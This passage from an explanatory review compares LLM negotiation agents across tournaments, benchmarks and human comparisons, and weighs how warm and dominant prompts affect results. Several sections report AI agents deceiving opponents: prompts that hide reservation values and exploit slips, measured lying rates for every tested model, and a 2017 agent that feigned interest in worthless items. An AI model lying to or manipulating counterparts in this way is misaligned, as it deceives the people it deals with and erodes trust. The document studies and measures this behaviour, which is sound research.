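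An entry called "Therapist 2.0" was almost as dominant, at 85, but scored 95 for warmth. Its instructions were to put rapport above everything else, ask about the other side's needs and label their emotions. But they also included opening with the most extreme offer allowed, hiding its reservation value and exploiting anything the other side let slip. It was good at reaching deals, creating value, claiming value and leaving the other side satisfied.

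The contrast suggests that coldness hurt the ruthless entry more than dominance did. This fits the regressions, in which dominance had almost no effect on the deal rate. Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless describe dominant agents as prone to impasses, partly because these agents had longer conversations and long conversations more often ended without a deal. This evidence is indirect, because conversations can also run long when the two sides' positions are far apart for reasons other than dominance.

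A warm prompt can also be ungenerous. "Mr. Nice Guy" scored 95 for warmth and only 25 for dominance. It was instructed to thank its opponents constantly, praise their reasoning, suggest ways for the seller of a table to find more customers, and then offer $0 for the table.

The overall winner, NegoMate, relied mainly on preparation. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, it worked through its role and goals, the importance of each issue, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities. It then compared several strategies and chose one. It reached agreement 81% of the time, compared with about 69% for multi-issue talks in general, and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for the other side's satisfaction. Since joint points hardly varied between deals, its high rank for value created is probably due in good part to how often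 it reached agreement.

Some entries tried to make opponents reveal private information. One of these claimed more value than any other agent but ranked in the bottom 4% for opponents' satisfaction. This lowered its overall rank, because the organisers counted both satisfaction and value claimed. A firm that cares only about its own points might have ranked the agents differently.

It is harder to say how much of the advantage came from warmth itself, because the entrants' prompts differed in many other ways. The prompt for Therapist 2.0 also told the agent to compare every offer with its fallback, to accept any deal that was better, and to agree at once when both sides wanted the same thing. This advice would help a cold agent as well as a warm one. An entry called "Loser" was told only to be the worst negotiator possible, and it scored 0 for both warmth and dominance. Entries like this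 make cold prompts look worse for reasons unrelated to coldness. A cleaner test would take one good prompt and change only its tone, as experiments with personality prompts try to do.

### The choice of agent as a game

An agent's average score in a tournament also depends on which other agents entered. A tough agent can score highly against weak agents that no sensible firm would use. Researchers can correct for this with an empirical meta-game, in which each player chooses an agent to negotiate on its behalf and the payoffs come from simulations.

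*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, applies this method to agents that divide a set of items. Each agent has its own values for the items, as in the hats-and-balls game. The paper compares nine variants of language models with agents trained by reinforcement learning and agents that follow simple rules.

As an invented example, suppose firms can choose between three agents, called Tough, Flexible and Yielding. Researchers run each pairing many times and average the points each agent earns, counting failed talks as zero. Each row shows one agent's average points against the agent named at the top of each column.

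| Agent | Against Tough | Against Flexible | Against Yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Flexible | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Yielding | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Two Tough agents usually fail to agree and average 1 point each. Every other pair shares 10 points, and a Tough agent takes most of them when paired with a Flexible or Yielding one. In a round-robin where every agent meets all three types equally often, including a copy of itself, Tough averages 5.3 points, Flexible 4.7 and Yielding 3.7, so Tough appears to be the best choice.

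But no firm has a reason to choose Yielding, because Flexible earns one point more against every opponent. Without Yielding, the best choice depends on how common Tough is. Let p be the share of firms that choose it, with the rest choosing Flexible. Then:

Tough's average = 1 × p + 7 × (1 − p) = 7 − 6p

Flexible's average = 3 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 2p

Both agents earn 4 points when p is one half. If fewer than half the firms chose Tough, a firm would earn more points by switching to it, and if more than half did, a firm would earn more by switching away from it. The even mix is therefore an equilibrium, in which no firm can do better by changing its agent. Tough's lead in the round-robin came entirely from its results against Yielding.

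An agent's regret is what a firm loses by choosing it instead of the best available agent, given the equilibrium mix:

Regret = best average available against the mix − this agent's average against the mix

Yielding earns 3 points against an even mix of Tough and Flexible, so its regret is 1. Tough and Flexible each have a regret of 0.

Firms can each choose an agent with zero regret and still all earn less than they could. If all firms chose Flexible, each would earn 5 points, one more than in equilibrium. That would not last, because a single firm could switch to Tough and earn 7. In equilibrium, a quarter of the talks are between two Tough agents, and most of these end without a deal, which all the firms would prefer to avoid.

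The simulated payoffs are estimates, and a small error in one cell could change the equilibrium. Smithline and colleagues measured this uncertainty by bootstrapping, a method that repeats the calculation on many random samples drawn from the recorded negotiations. If an agent's regret stays low across the samples, its good result is unlikely to come from a few lucky negotiations.

Researchers can use the same approach to compare language models outside negotiation. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark on social dilemmas, includes a meta-game in which each player selects a model to play for it.

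### Fair divisions and a rigid opponent

Smithline and colleagues also scored the agents on welfare and envy-freeness. Welfare is the total value the two sides place on what they receive. A division is envy-free if neither side would rather have the other's items.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose one agent values a bicycle at 8 points and a lamp and a rug at 1 point each, while another values the bicycle at 6 and the lamp and rug at 2 each. Welfare is highest, at 12, when the first agent takes the bicycle and the second takes the lamp and rug. But the second agent would prefer the bicycle, which it values at 6, to its own items, which it values at 4. Whichever agent goes without the bicycle will prefer the other's share, because both value the bicycle more than the lamp and rug combined.

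Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, achieved the best combination of welfare and fairness. They were also the least exploitable, meaning that an opponent could gain the least by using a strategy aimed at their weaknesses. In the invented example, an opponent that knows it will meet Flexible can use Tough to raise its score from 5 to 7, which lowers Flexible's score.

The Gemini and Claude models did worse in this respect. A rigid strategy that the researchers also called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in them. An agent's negotiations with other language models may not reveal such weaknesses, because a language model might respond to reasons, friendliness or small concessions in ways that a rigid program does not.

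Conceding to such an opponent can earn more than holding out. In the example, Flexible earns 3 points against Tough, while a second Tough agent that holds out earns only 1. A poor score against a rigid opponent could mean that an agent gave away more than necessary and should hold firmer, or that it refused a deal that was still better than none and should accept more.

*LLM Rationalis?*, which compares four language models with human negotiators, offers a possible explanation. It reports that the models opened near the extremes of the zone of possible agreement and aimed for fixed points regardless of their bargaining power or the context. Such an agent has no good way to adjust when the other side refuses to concede.

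However, when Smithline and colleagues added increasing amounts of strategic guidance to the prompts, the models made fewer blatant mistakes. The observed weaknesses therefore came partly from the prompts and may not be fixed traits of the models. All of these models are also several generations old, so the ranking of companies may no longer hold.

### Warmth against newer models and tougher opponents

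Warm agents won in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition because so many talks failed. Nearly a third of the multi-issue negotiations in the earlier analysis ended without a deal, so an agent could gain a lot by keeping its opponents negotiating. More recent models often agree far more readily. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment, for example, copies of the same model reached a deal 98.9% of the time.

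Warmer agents earn slightly fewer points per deal, and this difference starts to matter when nearly all talks succeed. The regressions predict 1,804 points per multi-issue deal for an agent that scores 0 on both measures, and 1,744 for one that scores 100 on warmth and 0 on the other measure. If failed talks earned nothing and the warm agent always reached a deal, the cold agent would earn more on average if it reached a deal in more than 97% of its talks.

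This calculation probably overstates how much warmth lowers an agent's score. Warm agents closed deals with difficult opponents where cold agents would have failed, and such deals tend to be on poor terms, which pulls down the warm agents' average. In negotiations that both would have closed, the gap may be smaller than 60 points or absent. Liang and Xu's agents had no instructions to insult or deceive each other, so a ruthless prompt could still drive a modern opponent away.

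Whether it does depends on why opponents walked out. Some of the ruthless entry's demands may have been worse for them than no deal, in which case they were right to refuse and a newer model should do the same. But if they left because the agent was rude, they gave up points. An agent that calculates what each offer is worth would take any profitable deal, however unpleasant the messages. In that case, warmth would earn less as models got better at following their payoff tables.

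There is some evidence against steady improvement of this kind. *LLM Rationalis?* found that better models did not negotiate better, but it compared only four models. Erdogan and colleagues tested ten newer models, and their results also differed widely. That experiment did not vary tone, so it cannot show whether those models would respond to a friendly opponent.

A different risk is that opponents will be chosen to exploit warm agents. The entrants got feedback after the preliminary round but could not rewrite their prompts in response to the final one. Firms that negotiate with the same suppliers every month could keep revising theirs. If they noticed that warm agents accepted worse terms to avoid an impasse, they could switch to tougher agents, as in the meta-game. Warm agents would then meet more of these opponents, and the tournament's averages would no longer predict their results.

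A warm agent can still be firm, though. Vaccaro and colleagues found no statistically significant interaction between warmth and dominance, so they had no evidence that dominance helps a warm agent less than a hostile one. Therapist 2.0 combined the two successfully. A tough opponent exploits an agent's readiness to accept bad terms. A designer can limit that readiness and keep the friendly wording by setting a firm reservation value and requiring something in return for each concession.

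Warmth may also matter less when one side has much more power. In an interview with Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, points out that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side treats it badly. A large retailer would then lose few deals by being cold to a supplier that depends on it. In a more balanced negotiation, the other side has good enough alternatives to leave.

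Vaccaro and colleagues compare their result with the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which "nice" strategies did best at a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The parallel is fairly loose. A nice strategy in Axelrod's game never betrayed the other player first, and it succeeded partly because the same two players met many times and could punish a betrayal. In the 2025 competition, warmth meant tone and empathy, and each negotiation was a separate encounter.

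If agents could remember earlier negotiations, a friendly one might build up trust, but its opponents might learn how far they could push it. Smithline and colleagues' method could help show which effect is stronger. Researchers would have agents using the submitted prompts negotiate repeatedly on a current model, add rigid opponents like Tough, and calculate whether any firm would still choose the warm prompts.

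## Comparisons with human negotiators

A tournament shows which agent does best against other agents, but a firm considering using an agent instead of an employee also needs to know how a person would have done in the same talks. People are an imperfect standard because many start out assuming a fixed pie and miss trades that would benefit both sides, so an agent can beat them and still leave value unclaimed.

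### Cases from a business school

Zhu and colleagues built their benchmark, PieArena, from cases that business schools use to teach negotiation. They collected 167 negotiations by students at the end of a course at an elite American university, and more than 25,000 between models. The two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds. Each side has private instructions that state its payoffs and its fallback.

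| Case | What the two sides settle | Who negotiated |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting job | Six terms, including start date, office, salary and signing bonus | Pairs of students; copies of the same model |
| Executive job | Seven terms, including location, remote work, salary and vacation | Students against GPT-5; different models |
| Licence for a health compound | An upfront payment, and a bonus if regulators approve the compound | Different models |
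| Storm clean-up | One price | Different models |
| Property sale | One price | Students against GPT-5 |

In the consulting case, the firm and the candidate can both gain by changing the form of payment. A dollar of signing bonus costs the firm slightly more than a dollar of salary, but the candidate has a debt and values early cash more than salary, up to a limit. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each dollar of bonus costs the firm $1.05 and is worth $1.30 to the candidate. Moving $10,000 from salary to bonus then costs the firm $500 and gains the candidate $3,000, so a further salary cut of between $500 and $3,000 would leave both better off.

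The trade in the licence case is possible because the inventor thinks approval is much more likely than the firm does. If the inventor puts the chance at 60% and the firm at 10%, a $10 million bonus for approval is worth $6 million to the inventor and costs the firm $1 million, each by its own estimate. PieArena counts the $5 million difference as joint surplus, although the two estimates cannot both be right.

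Zhu and colleagues screened models heavily before settling on the 13 in the results below. They started with 326 and dropped 94 that did not respond reliably. The other 232 then played six rounds of a case in which the two sides' demands were incompatible, so the right result was always no deal. Only 149 refused a deal every time. Of those, 20 completed the consulting case in all six attempts, with matching terms that were better than both sides' fallbacks. The researchers then removed unstable models and near-duplicates and added some newer releases. A model picked at random from the original list would probably do much worse than these 13.

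### Pairs of students and pairs of models

In the consulting case, 23 pairs of students achieved an average efficiency of 0.874. Copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.960, copies of Gemini 3 Pro 0.953, and copies of Grok 4 0.943, all higher than the students by more than chance would explain. Six models did clearly worse than the students, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.800 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.754. The results for the remaining four were inconclusive.

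Claude Opus 4.5's results also varied far less from pair to pair than the students' did. Its average shortfall has a margin of error of only 0.012, so its copies kept settling on packages that fell short by nearly the same amount.

The models' averages include only games that ended in a deal. Each model played itself 20 times, and GPT-5 reached a deal 19 times, Gemini 3 Pro 20 times and Grok 4 18 times. If failures count as zero, GPT-5 (0.91) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.95) still score above the students, but Grok 4 (0.85) does not. The students' scores vary too little to include a zero, so either every pair reached a deal or their average also leaves out failures. If it leaves out failures, Grok 4 might still be ahead of the students when failures count as zero for both.

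### A record and a plan before each message

Zhu and colleagues also tested each model with a scaffold that adds two private steps before every message. In the first, the model updates a record of what each side has offered, the best complete package the other side has proposed, and how much the other side seems to care about each issue. It must mark each of these priorities as stated or guessed.

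In the second step, the model uses the record to plan its next message by setting a goal for the round, deciding which issues to trade and drafting an offer. The prompt for this step advises it to open ambitiously, to concede on issues that matter less to it in return for gains on those that matter more, to resist any offer worse than one the other side has already made, and to accept once the best available deal is good enough.

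With the scaffold, efficiency in agreed deals rose significantly for six of the 13 models, and none remained significantly below the students. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 0.800 to 0.903. The strongest models barely changed because they had little to gain. The table lists the six models that improved, then two that did not. The last two columns multiply efficiency by the deal rate, so a negotiation without a deal counts as zero.

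| Model | Agreed deals, without scaffold | Agreed deals, with scaffold | Deals out of 20, without / with | All talks, without scaffold | All talks, with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 | 19 / 15 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 | 20 / 12 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 | 19 / 20 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 | 0.934 | 18 / 18 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
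| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 | 18 / 16 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.814 | 0.891 | 16 / 16 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 19 / 19 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 0.948 | 20 / 18 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Of the six models that improved with the scaffold, only Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and ERNIE 4.5 still gain when failed talks are counted. GPT-4.1 gains nothing, and Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash do worse with the scaffold. Gemini 2.5 Flash's drop from 20 deals to 12 is too large to attribute to chance, but chance could explain Grok 3's drop from 19 to 15. Some of the failures may be clerical, because a deal counts only if both sides' final records match on every term, but they would still leave a user without a contract. Zhu and colleagues describe the scaffold as a floor under weak models' performance, but that holds only for talks that end in a deal.

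In a test of which step mattered, 12 of the models had the record but no plan. Three improved significantly, compared with six when the models had both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the three, but its gain was no longer significant with the plan added. Planning therefore seems to help many models but not all.

### Ranking agents by their share

Each model also negotiated with each of the others in the executive-job, licence and clean-up cases. Many rankings count only wins and losses, so they would treat a 51–49 split the same as a 90–10 split. Zhu and colleagues used the size of the gap. In the first version of their paper, the expected gap between the surplus shares of agents A and B was:

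Expected gap = tanh[(A's skill − B's skill + first-speaker effect + role effect) ÷ 2]

The S-shaped function tanh keeps the gap between −1 and 1. The first-speaker effect is positive when A opens the talks and negative when B does, and the role effect adjusts for one role being easier than the other, as the recruiter's might be. If both effects are zero and A's skill exceeds B's by 0.4, the expected gap is about 0.20, or a split of 60 to 40. The skill values are fitted to all the negotiations at once, so the order of the matches doesn't affect the ranking, whereas it can affect the Elo ratings used in chess. The current version of the paper uses a related model that makes the same two adjustments.

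The ranking depended heavily on the number of issues. The current version measures skill relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is set to zero. Without the scaffold, GPT-5 led the price-only case with 0.46, well ahead of Grok 4.1 Fast with 0.13, and Claude Opus 4.5 was eleventh of 13 with −0.32. In the two cases with several issues, Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 0.18 and GPT-5 fourth with 0.02, but the margins of error are wide enough that the order at the top could easily change. When both sides used the scaffold, Grok 3 and GPT-5 were nearly tied for first in the multi-issue ranking.

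Claude Opus 4.5's first place is surprising because its copies did poorly in the consulting case, where they left a fifth of the possible surplus unclaimed. In the multi-issue cases, it took an average of 58.9% of the surplus against other models. Differences between the cases may explain the contrast, but an agent can also take most of a surplus that it has done little to enlarge. When both sides had the scaffold, its share fell to 50.8%. A firm that gives its agent the scaffold may therefore lose part of the benefit once its competitors do the same.

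### Students against GPT-5

GPT-5 was the only model that negotiated with people. In the property sale, it was the buyer and the students were the sellers. They reached a deal in 82 of 89 sessions, and the main analysis uses 68 of these, balanced by who spoke first and whether GPT-5 had the scaffold. Every deal divided the same $200,000 surplus. On average, the students got 39.7% of it (95% interval 35.5% to 44.2%) and GPT-5 got 60.3%. GPT-5's share was 58.1% without the scaffold and 62.4% with it, a difference that chance could explain.

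GPT-5's lead over the students is too large to be chance, but part of it may come from playing the buyer. Students never played that role, and no two students negotiated this case with each other, so these results can't show whether buyers generally do better in it, for instance because the instructions suggest a low opening price. Swapping the roles would have shown how much of the lead was due to the role.

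In the executive-job case, the students and GPT-5 did swap roles. The students had just had lessons on how to approach such negotiations, and GPT-5 always had the scaffold. They reached a deal in 51 of 55 sessions, of which the researchers analysed a balanced set of 40. In that set, the students took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%. A difference at least this large would appear about one time in four if the two were equally good (p = 0.27).

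This result does not show that GPT-5 and the students negotiated equally well. The 95% interval for the students' share runs from 44.5% to 62.9%, which is compatible with a modest advantage for GPT-5 or a large one for the students. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it was at least 0.465 standard deviations. By the paper's figures, that is a gap of about 14,000 points in an average surplus of 51,000, equivalent to a 64% to 36% split. The study could therefore have missed a much smaller gap that many firms would still care about.

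The current version of the paper compares students with GPT-5 using a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The results were 3.1 times as likely if the two were equal as if one had a systematic advantage. A reader who started out thinking these possibilities equally likely should now give equality a probability of about 76%, which is some support but leaves considerable doubt. The paper does not report a test for equality, which would need to set the largest difference that counts as negligible and then show that the true difference is probably smaller.

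The paper's wording has changed accordingly. The first version, from February 2026, claimed evidence of "AGI-level performance" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). It said that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained students, and elsewhere that several agents matched or exceeded top business-school students. Several models beat student pairs in the consulting case, but only GPT-5 negotiated against students. The current version interprets the executive-job result only as "no evidence of a medium-or-larger difference", which is a fair reading of the shares.

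Even a precise comparison of shares would not show whether GPT-5 was as good as a student at finding trades, because both sides of a session contribute to the joint surplus and no student pairs played the executive-job case as a baseline. The evidence on creating value comes from the consulting case, in which GPT-5 negotiated with another copy of itself. GPT-5 might create less value with a person who is slower to reveal priorities, or more with one who explains them well.

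The students' incentives were also weak. They had to analyse their performance in a written assignment and expected individual feedback, but the financial incentive was a $200 lottery prize for completed deals, which rewards reaching an agreement more than getting good terms. Zhu and colleagues cite a review of 74 experiments in which larger payments made no substantial difference to average bargaining behaviour.

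They also defend the use of students by citing a 2011 study by Herbst and Schwarz, in which professionals did not significantly outperform trained students. That argument has the same weakness as the claim about GPT-5, because a non-significant difference does not show that the two groups are equal. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models, such as the GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 tested by Erdogan and colleagues, might do better against the same students.

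### Lies, arithmetic and bad deals

Agents can win similar shares by different means. To count lies, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 read each transcript alongside both sides' private instructions. A statement counted as a lie if the speaker invented a fact, such as a boss's refusal, or misstated its own fallback or the rules of the case. Vague remarks like "budget is tight" did not count. The table covers negotiations between different models without the scaffold, and its last two columns cover only the multi-issue cases.

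| Model | Lies per 100 messages, several issues | Lies per 100 messages, price only | Calculated its own payoff correctly | Deals below its own fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | 24 | 95% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 35 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 | 38 | 5% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 | 36 | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 50 | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 29 | 99.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 | 30 | 12% | 4% |
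| Grok 3 | 8 | 35 | 15% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 7 | 21 | 94% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 6 | 47 | 96% | 0.4% |

All the models lied, and 12 of the 13 lied more often when price was the only issue. The researchers argue that an agent with only one number to discuss has to persuade with uncheckable claims about its costs, its deadline or other quotes. The exception, Gemini 3 Pro, lied twice as often in the multi-issue cases. Only one case was about price alone, so its scenario may also explain the difference. It involved an urgent clean-up after a storm, which gives both sides an obvious reason to invent a rival quote or a deadline.

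The measured rates of lying depend on who judges the transcripts. When eight different models judged the same transcripts, they agreed only weakly on which statements were lies. The researchers chose GPT-5 as the judge because its counts came closest to those of two human readers on 96 transcripts, with a correlation of 0.755. The human counts aren't a firm standard either, since the two readers' counts correlated with each other at 0.64.

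Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the surplus. In 3,270 multi-issue deals that benefited both sides, an agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent took 3.2 percentage points more on average, a small gain for so much extra lying. The lies may not have caused the gain, since an aggressive agent may both lie more and demand more. The analysis also excludes failed negotiations, so it would miss any deals that lying prevented.

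GPT-5.2 rated each agent's suitability for repeat business, and agents that took more surplus tended to get lower ratings. When two agents' ratings differed by a typical amount, the higher-rated agent took 1.8 points less surplus. A typical difference in lying had a link of about the same strength, but the agent that lied more took more surplus. Part of the link between ratings and surplus was built in, because the instructions told GPT-5.2 to mark down one-sided demands.

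The models differed most in arithmetic. GPT-5.2 calculated its own payoff correctly in every multi-issue deal, while GPT-4.1 did so in 5%. More accurate agents did not take a measurably larger share once the analysis controlled for lasting differences between models. But those differences account for most of the variation in accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about whether a firm should prefer a model that is better at arithmetic.

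Five of the 13 models signed some multi-issue deals that were worth less to them than no deal. ERNIE 4.5 did this most often, in 7% of its deals, followed by the three models that were worst at arithmetic. The fifth model, o4-mini, did it in 0.4% of its deals. The scaffold cut ERNIE 4.5's rate to about 2% but raised GPT-4.1's from 3% to 10%. GPT-4.1 also lied more with the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 lied less.

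### Equal totals from different offers

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models that played the same game separately. The game has three players and two, three or four colours of chip, and each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player privately draws a value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour, so players can gain by trading chips to whoever values them most.

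Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, with three turns each and no conversation. The other two players accept or refuse at the same time, and if both accept, one is chosen at random to make the trade. The researchers measure efficiency against the largest total gain possible without leaving any player worse off than at the start.

The researchers recruited 216 Americans online and paid them $4 plus whatever their chips gained in value in one of two games. The average payment was about $12. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then played the same 144 games from the same starting positions, as did agents running a purpose-built statistical program. These Bayesian agents keep a list of values that the other players might have and cross off any that contradict what those players accept or refuse. They choose offers by a simple rule:

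Expected gain from an offer = chance that someone accepts × own gain if they do

The Bayesian agents achieved the largest totals, 74% to 80% of the maximum, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o achieved between 54% and 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45%. In the games with three colours, people reached 59% and GPT-4o 62%, so GPT-4o would seem a fair substitute for a person if judged by the total alone.

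People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and often proposed trades that would leave them worse off. Other copies of the same model usually accepted these offers. People's offers were refused more often, even though they looked fairer. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused.

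Such different offers can produce the same total. For example, player A in the game values a blue chip at $0.20 and player B values it at $0.90. A might offer five blue chips for some number of green ones.

| Green chips A asks for | A's gain | B's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $3.00 | $0.50 | $3.50 |
| 5 | $1.50 | $2.00 | $3.50 |
| 2 | $0.00 | $3.50 | $3.50 |

Green chips work like money here, so the number traded only affects how the benefit is divided. A also doesn't have all the information in the table. If B valued blue chips at $0.70, it would lose $0.50 on the first offer and refuse it, but would still accept the other two. Asking for less makes a trade more likely but leaves A with a smaller gain.

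A group of GPT-4o copies loses nothing through this generosity, but a single GPT-4o agent could lose a lot among players who held firm on their own offers. Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so they did not measure how much such an agent would lose to people or to the Bayesian agents.

The Bayesian agents' success also depended on who they played against. Bayesian agents accept any trade that brings them an immediate gain, however lopsided, so a proposer who asks for too much loses at most a turn. People might refuse a lopsided offer on principle, or remember it the next time they played the proposer.

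A profitable early trade can prevent a better one later. In one game, a player traded nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, someone offered ten blue chips for ten red, which would have gained the player $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left. Qian and colleagues report that GPT-4o often used up its chips in this way. Their analysis covers only moves that brought an immediate gain, and includes offers only if someone accepted them, so it leaves out the many offers that would have lost the proposer money.

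A more elaborate prompt, in which the model drafted several offers and then chose one, did not substantially improve either model's results. Both models date from 2024, but two later models the researchers tried, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, could not reliably propose valid trades. The game also did not let the models converse, so a generous agent could not ask what the others wanted before giving up chips.

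## Experiments that change the prompt, the planning or the training

A developer whose agent misses trades or gives value away can rewrite its prompt, make it follow a planning procedure, hand part of the work to an ordinary program, or retrain the model. Any of these changes can raise the agent's average score by increasing the deal rate, the joint surplus, or the agent's share of the same surplus.

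### Personality prompts

Changing the prompt takes the least work, and it can have large effects. In the supply-chain talks, changing how patient the prompt said a party was changed how the parties divided the profit. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, warm prompts raised the deal rate.

An earlier study, *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (Noh and Chang, 2024), gave ten GPT-4 Turbo agents different personalities. Each agent's prompt described it as high or low on one of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The agents negotiated over $100 in 1,000 games and over ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes in another 500. They had six rounds to agree, and both got nothing if they failed.

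When agents bargained over the single sum, the disagreeable ones exploited the agreeable ones. If they reached a deal, the disagreeable agent took $67 when it made the first offer and $59 when it went second. Its toughness also prevented some deals. When it made the first offer, it never reached a deal with highly conscientious agents, agents low in openness or other disagreeable agents.

When they negotiated over the three goods, disagreeable and agreeable agents got much more even results, because their interests were complementary. The first player valued a crepe at $3, a banana at $2 and an apple at $1, and the second player had the reverse values. Each player would get $30 if they split every good equally, but $40 if the first took the crepes, the second took the apples and they shared the bananas equally.

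Suppose the first player is greedy and takes all the bananas as well as the crepes. It then has $50, but the second player still has ten apples worth $30, as much as under the even split. When two agents divide a single sum of money, each extra dollar for one is a dollar less for the other, but here each crepe the first player demands is worth $3 to it and only $1 to the second player.

Complementary interests limit how much an agent can lose to exploitation but don't prevent it, since $50 out of $80 is still a lopsided share. Being disagreeable didn't help agents find the trade either. The agreeable agents' best results against disagreeable ones were close to the Pareto frontier, while the disagreeable agents moved towards it less effectively.

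The deal rate was 64.3% over the single sum and 89.0% over the three goods, a difference that came from the game rather than the prompts. Within each game, the personalities that reached agreement most often had the highest average payoffs. Many failures were wasteful, since 64 of the 130 multi-issue games that went to the last round ended with an agent refusing the final offer and both sides getting nothing.

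These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, and a list of adjectives such as "slow to anger" changes many things about an agent at once. Noh and Chang also did not test negotiations over several issues in which both sides had the same priorities. A disagreeable agent might have done as well in those as it did when bargaining over a single sum.

### A planning procedure built on fairness

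A planning procedure tells an agent what to work out before it writes a message. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic LLM*, designed one, which they call a workflow, for the hats-and-balls game. It assumes that people will accept only envy-free divisions, in which neither side prefers the other's share. The agent works through four steps:

1. It considers every set of values the other side might have, given that the whole pile is worth 10 points to each side. At first it treats them all as equally likely.
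2. Among the divisions that it would not envy, and that the other side might not envy either, it looks for the one that earns it the most points.
3. It proposes that division.
4. If the other side refuses, it concludes that the other side either envies its share or hopes for a better offer. It updates its beliefs about the other side's values and returns to the second step.

The update blends the old belief with the one that Bayes' rule gives after a refusal:

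New belief = (1 − λ) × old belief + λ × belief given the refusal

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight a single refusal carries.

Suppose the pile holds a book, a hat and three balls. The agent values the book at 1 point, the hat at 3 and each ball at 2. It may open by asking for the hat and all three balls, worth 9 points, because the other side might care only about the book. But the other side values the book at 1, the hat at 0 and each ball at 3, so it refuses. Once the agent has worked out these values, the most it can ask for without causing envy is the book, the hat and one ball. That gives it 6 points and leaves the other side with two balls, which are worth 6 points to that side.

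The total is 12, although 13 is possible if the other side gets all three balls. The agent would then have a book and a hat, which together are worth 4 points to it, and would envy the other side's balls, which it values at 6. The procedure therefore gives up one point of joint surplus for fairness.

Hua and colleagues tested the workflow on 44 games in which the two sides had very similar values and an envy-free division existed. The two sides can gain little from trade in such games. A random division would yield an average total of 10 points, while the best fair divisions average 12.48. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for two agents without the workflow and the second is for two agents with it. The last column is the average over all games divided by the deal rate.

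| Model | Deals | Joint points, all games | Joint points, agreed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% / 100% | 11.11 / 12.11 | 11.6 / 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 64% / 100% | 7.14 / 12.18 | 11.2 / 12.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% / 100% | 5.70 / 12.31 | 11.9 / 12.3 |

For GPT-4o and Opus, most of the improvement came from reaching deals that they had previously failed to reach. Their deals also got better. GPT-4o's went from about half of the possible gain over a random division, which yields 10 points, to nearly nine tenths. The comparison may understate this improvement, because the deals reached without the workflow may have come from the easier games.

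The agents did not need to know the other side's values exactly, because many different sets of values lead to the same best division. Opus ruled out the true values in about a fifth of cases, yet its pairs had the highest total.

The workflow puts an agent at a disadvantage when its opponent doesn't use it. Hua and colleagues tested this with three models, giving the workflow to either the first or the second speaker, and the agent without it scored higher in all six cases. An agent using the workflow asks only for what the other side might consider fair, while its opponent has no such restriction.

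But an agent can score below its opponent and still score higher than it did without the workflow. When only one agent adopted the workflow, its score rose in four of the six cases. The score of the Opus agent that spoke first rose from 2.68 to 5.09, because deals became almost twice as common. The clearest exception was the Sonnet agent that spoke first, whose score fell from 5.55 to 4.88.

Hua and colleagues conclude that Sonnet agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better without the workflow although both would gain if both used it. This conclusion depends on an apparent error in their payoff matrix, which gives the second speaker 5.07 points when it alone uses the workflow. Their results give 5.70, which matches the reported total for that pairing. If 5.70 is correct, the second speaker does slightly better with the workflow than without it (5.57) when the first speaker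 doesn't use it, so two agents without the workflow are not in equilibrium. However, a difference that small over 44 games could be due to chance.

A dishonest opponent could also mislead the update, which assumes that the other side refuses offers for the reasons in the model. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and an opponent like the 2017 agent that feigned interest in worthless items might pose it.

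### Inferring priorities with a separate program

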